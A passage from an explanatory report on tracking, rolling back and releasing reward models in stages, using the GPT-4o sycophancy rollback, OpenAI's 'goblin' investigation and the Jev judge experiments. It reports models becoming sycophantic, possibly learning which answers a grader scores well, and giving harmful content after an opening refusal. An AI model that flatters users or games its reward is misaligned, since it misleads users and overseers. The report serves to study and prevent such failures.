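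Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, show how to check a judge when its version changes. They used Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful, as the reward for training a policy. They had set a confidence threshold of 0.93, the lowest value at which the judge's confident verdicts on 100 labelled examples were at least 95% accurate. When version 1.14.0 replaced 1.13.0, they rescored all 4,324 of their test items, which cost 14 cents. The two versions agreed on 98.2 to 99.3% of verdicts, depending on the dataset.

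Choosing the threshold afresh would have moved it to 0.86 because of one or two examples. Lee and colleagues kept it at 0.93 because the new version still met the 95% standard there, and would change it only if that failed. This seems a sensible policy for any recorded threshold, since it keeps the threshold from shifting with noise. However, it comes from a single, mild version change. Even at 98.2% agreement, 18 verdicts in every 1,000 differ, and they could all concern the same rule.

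### Linking each policy to its scorers

A second record must link each policy to every scorer used to train it. For each assistant, the support company would note the starting checkpoint, the KL reference, the versions and weights of the scorers, and the training steps in which each scorer was used. It should also note which later datasets contain that assistant's responses. If the round-six reward model turns out to have lost the privacy rule, the company can list every assistant trained against it and every assistant trained on those assistants' responses.

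OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) illustrates how easy the second kind of connection is to miss. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. Staff noticed in November 2025 but didn't find it alarming. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and they found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". They then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, a reward signal meant to encourage the nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher.

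That signal applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate without the prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit transferred during reinforcement learning and could then be reinforced when the model's own outputs were used as fine-tuning data. It found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with that personality. OpenAI had to tell its coding tool, in the prompt, not to mention them. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 itself trained against the faulty signal, so we can't tell whether the habit came from inherited data or direct reward. A record of the scorers and datasets used for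 each model would show which.

In *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) propose that after a reward is corrected, the affected responses and checkpoints should be rechecked before training continues. They present this as a direction for research, which suggests that it isn't yet routine.

### Why restoring the reward model is not enough

Suppose the round-six assistant has begun to leak, and the company restores the round-five reward model. Nothing changes for customers, because the assistant's behaviour is in its own weights and the reward model plays no part when the assistant answers them.

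More training against the old reward model might repair the assistant. In theory, training to the optimum with the same reference leads to the same policy from any starting point. But in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, policies that had overoptimised didn't recover even with better reward models.

The old reward model may also fail to penalize the new fault. If the round-six assistant has learned to flatter customers, and nobody labelled flattery before round six, the old model may score flattering and plain answers alike, in which case training on its scores would not discourage flattery.

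Rollback means restoring the old assistant along with the system prompt, filters and other settings it ran with. To resume training from that point, the company also needs the matching reward model, scaling constants, adaptive penalty weight, optimiser state and position in the data. Most training software can save part of this. Of the 14 frameworks Zhang and colleagues reviewed, 13 can recover an interrupted run, but only five have a mechanism for deciding which version to accept. Without that decision, the company may not know which checkpoint to restore.

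### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known rollback of this kind is of a GPT-4o update that changed the mix of reward signals. OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update added a signal from users' ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

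Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal that had limited sycophancy. In a hypothetical example, a flattering answer starts one point behind an honest one, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.4. Any one change leaves the flattering answer 0.6 behind, but all three put it 0.2 ahead, so testing the changes separately would miss the problem.

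OpenAI called this an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, likewise reports that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. These accounts agree about user feedback, but none describes a reward model that forgot a rule when it was retrained. The primary signal may have been as good as before but given less weight.

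In the release tests, offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in an A/B test, in which a small group gets the new version, seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and no deployment evaluation tracked it. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive user results and later said that this was the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the answers, which is roughly what the new reward signal measured. Both were therefore likely to favour flattery.

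According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and OpenAI chose it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. When a failure leads to a new test, a company should also run that test on the version it plans to restore.

### The promises and what followed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to broaden its other evaluations. It said behaviour problems could block a launch, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions and even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for volunteers in some cases, and said it would explain incremental updates and their known limitations.

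Good evidence supports the sycophancy tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for its replacement, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, but the card doesn't specify whether the same grader produced both the reward and the test results. If it did, some of the improvement could come from the model learning which answers that grader scores well.

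OpenAI has also expanded its other evaluations. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new test sets with the update of 3 October 2025, including one on emotional reliance, and compared the updated default model with the version of 15 August. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation that changes with the model's answers. In August 2026, it published safety evaluations for an update to GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, so at least some incremental releases now have their own documents. It is harder to check from outside whether OpenAI gives testers' doubts more weight than it did. The goblin habit lasted through several releases before anyone traced it, though it was a far smaller fault.

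OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, its goblin investigation and the training section of the GPT-5 card include no reward-model version or retraining date. The GPT-5 card compares policy models category by category and reports that the new main model was significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual outputs to be of low severity. Outsiders could not trace such a drop to a particular reward model. Meta's dated reward models remain the fullest public record, but Meta has not released their weights, data or results for individual constraints.

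### Releasing a new reward model in stages

The GPT-4o case supports deciding in advance what would stop a release. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) recommends that every update include an explicit decision, the evidence for it, a change log and a workable way to roll back. The support company could apply this recommendation at four points.

| Stage | What happens | Stop if |
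|---|---|---|
| Scoring in parallel | Both reward models score every new response, but only the old scores train the assistant | A reviewer confirms a serious negative flip, or a constraint's margin falls below a preset limit |
| Limited policy run | A copy of the assistant trains against the new model for a few hundred steps | Violations on tempting prompts increase |
| Limited deployment | 1% of customers get the new assistant | An automatic search finds a leak, or a tester raises an objection that nobody can resolve |
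| Full use | Everyone gets the new assistant, and the old one stays ready | A leak is confirmed, or another monitored measure crosses its limit |

Parallel scoring does not affect customers, so it can run for weeks. But it covers only what the existing assistant writes, and the company has to add saved leaks to it.

Lee and colleagues offer a rule that can be adapted for the limited policy run. They measure the share of responses to harmful prompts that are harmful but that the judge confidently passes, and compare the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299. They accept the reward if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change is below zero and reject it if the whole interval is above zero. If the interval includes zero, people read a sample. They fixed only the first part of their protocol in advance, so the rule is a recommendation based on their results, and they did not test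 it on fresh cases.

Their experiments show why the run is worth doing, because two rewards from the same judge, with the same offline test results, had different effects. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy either on the probability Jev gave or on a score of 1 if the probability of harm was below one half and 0 otherwise. The 1-or-0 reward appeared to work on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, where the attack success rate fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. But the harm that the judge confidently passed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. With the probability as the reward, that harm fell in all 11 runs on two policies, significantly in seven.

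In these runs, separate AI judges that took no part in the reward decided which responses counted as harmful. One such judge is not enough, because two can give different results. When a different classifier supplied the reward, passed harm did not change in either run by one outside judge's labels, but by the other's it more than doubled in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the disputed responses opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful content. Outside judges can also flag harmless responses. Two annotators checked a sample of responses that the main outside judge had flagged but Jev had confidently passed, and they found only 13.3% of them harmful. The annotators often disagreed, so this figure is rough.

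The limited deployment can't establish that leaks are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the assistant leaks on fewer than one in 10,000 tempting prompts, the company needs about 30,000 of them without a leak. If the company handles a million conversations a day, the limited deployment covers 1% of them, and 2% of those invite a leak, that gives 200 tempting prompts a day, so the test would take 150 days. Limited deployment is better at revealing common faults that nobody had thought to test for, as sycophancy was. That works only if testers' objections can stop the release even when the averages look good.

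After full release, the company still has to watch for slow changes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* suggests tracking the distribution of scores, the rate of rejected responses, disagreement between scorers, and responses that earn unusually high rewards but do poorly on independent checks. If one of these crosses its limit, the company should restore the old assistant before looking for the cause. OpenAI needed about a day to switch back, so practising the switch in advance would be wise.
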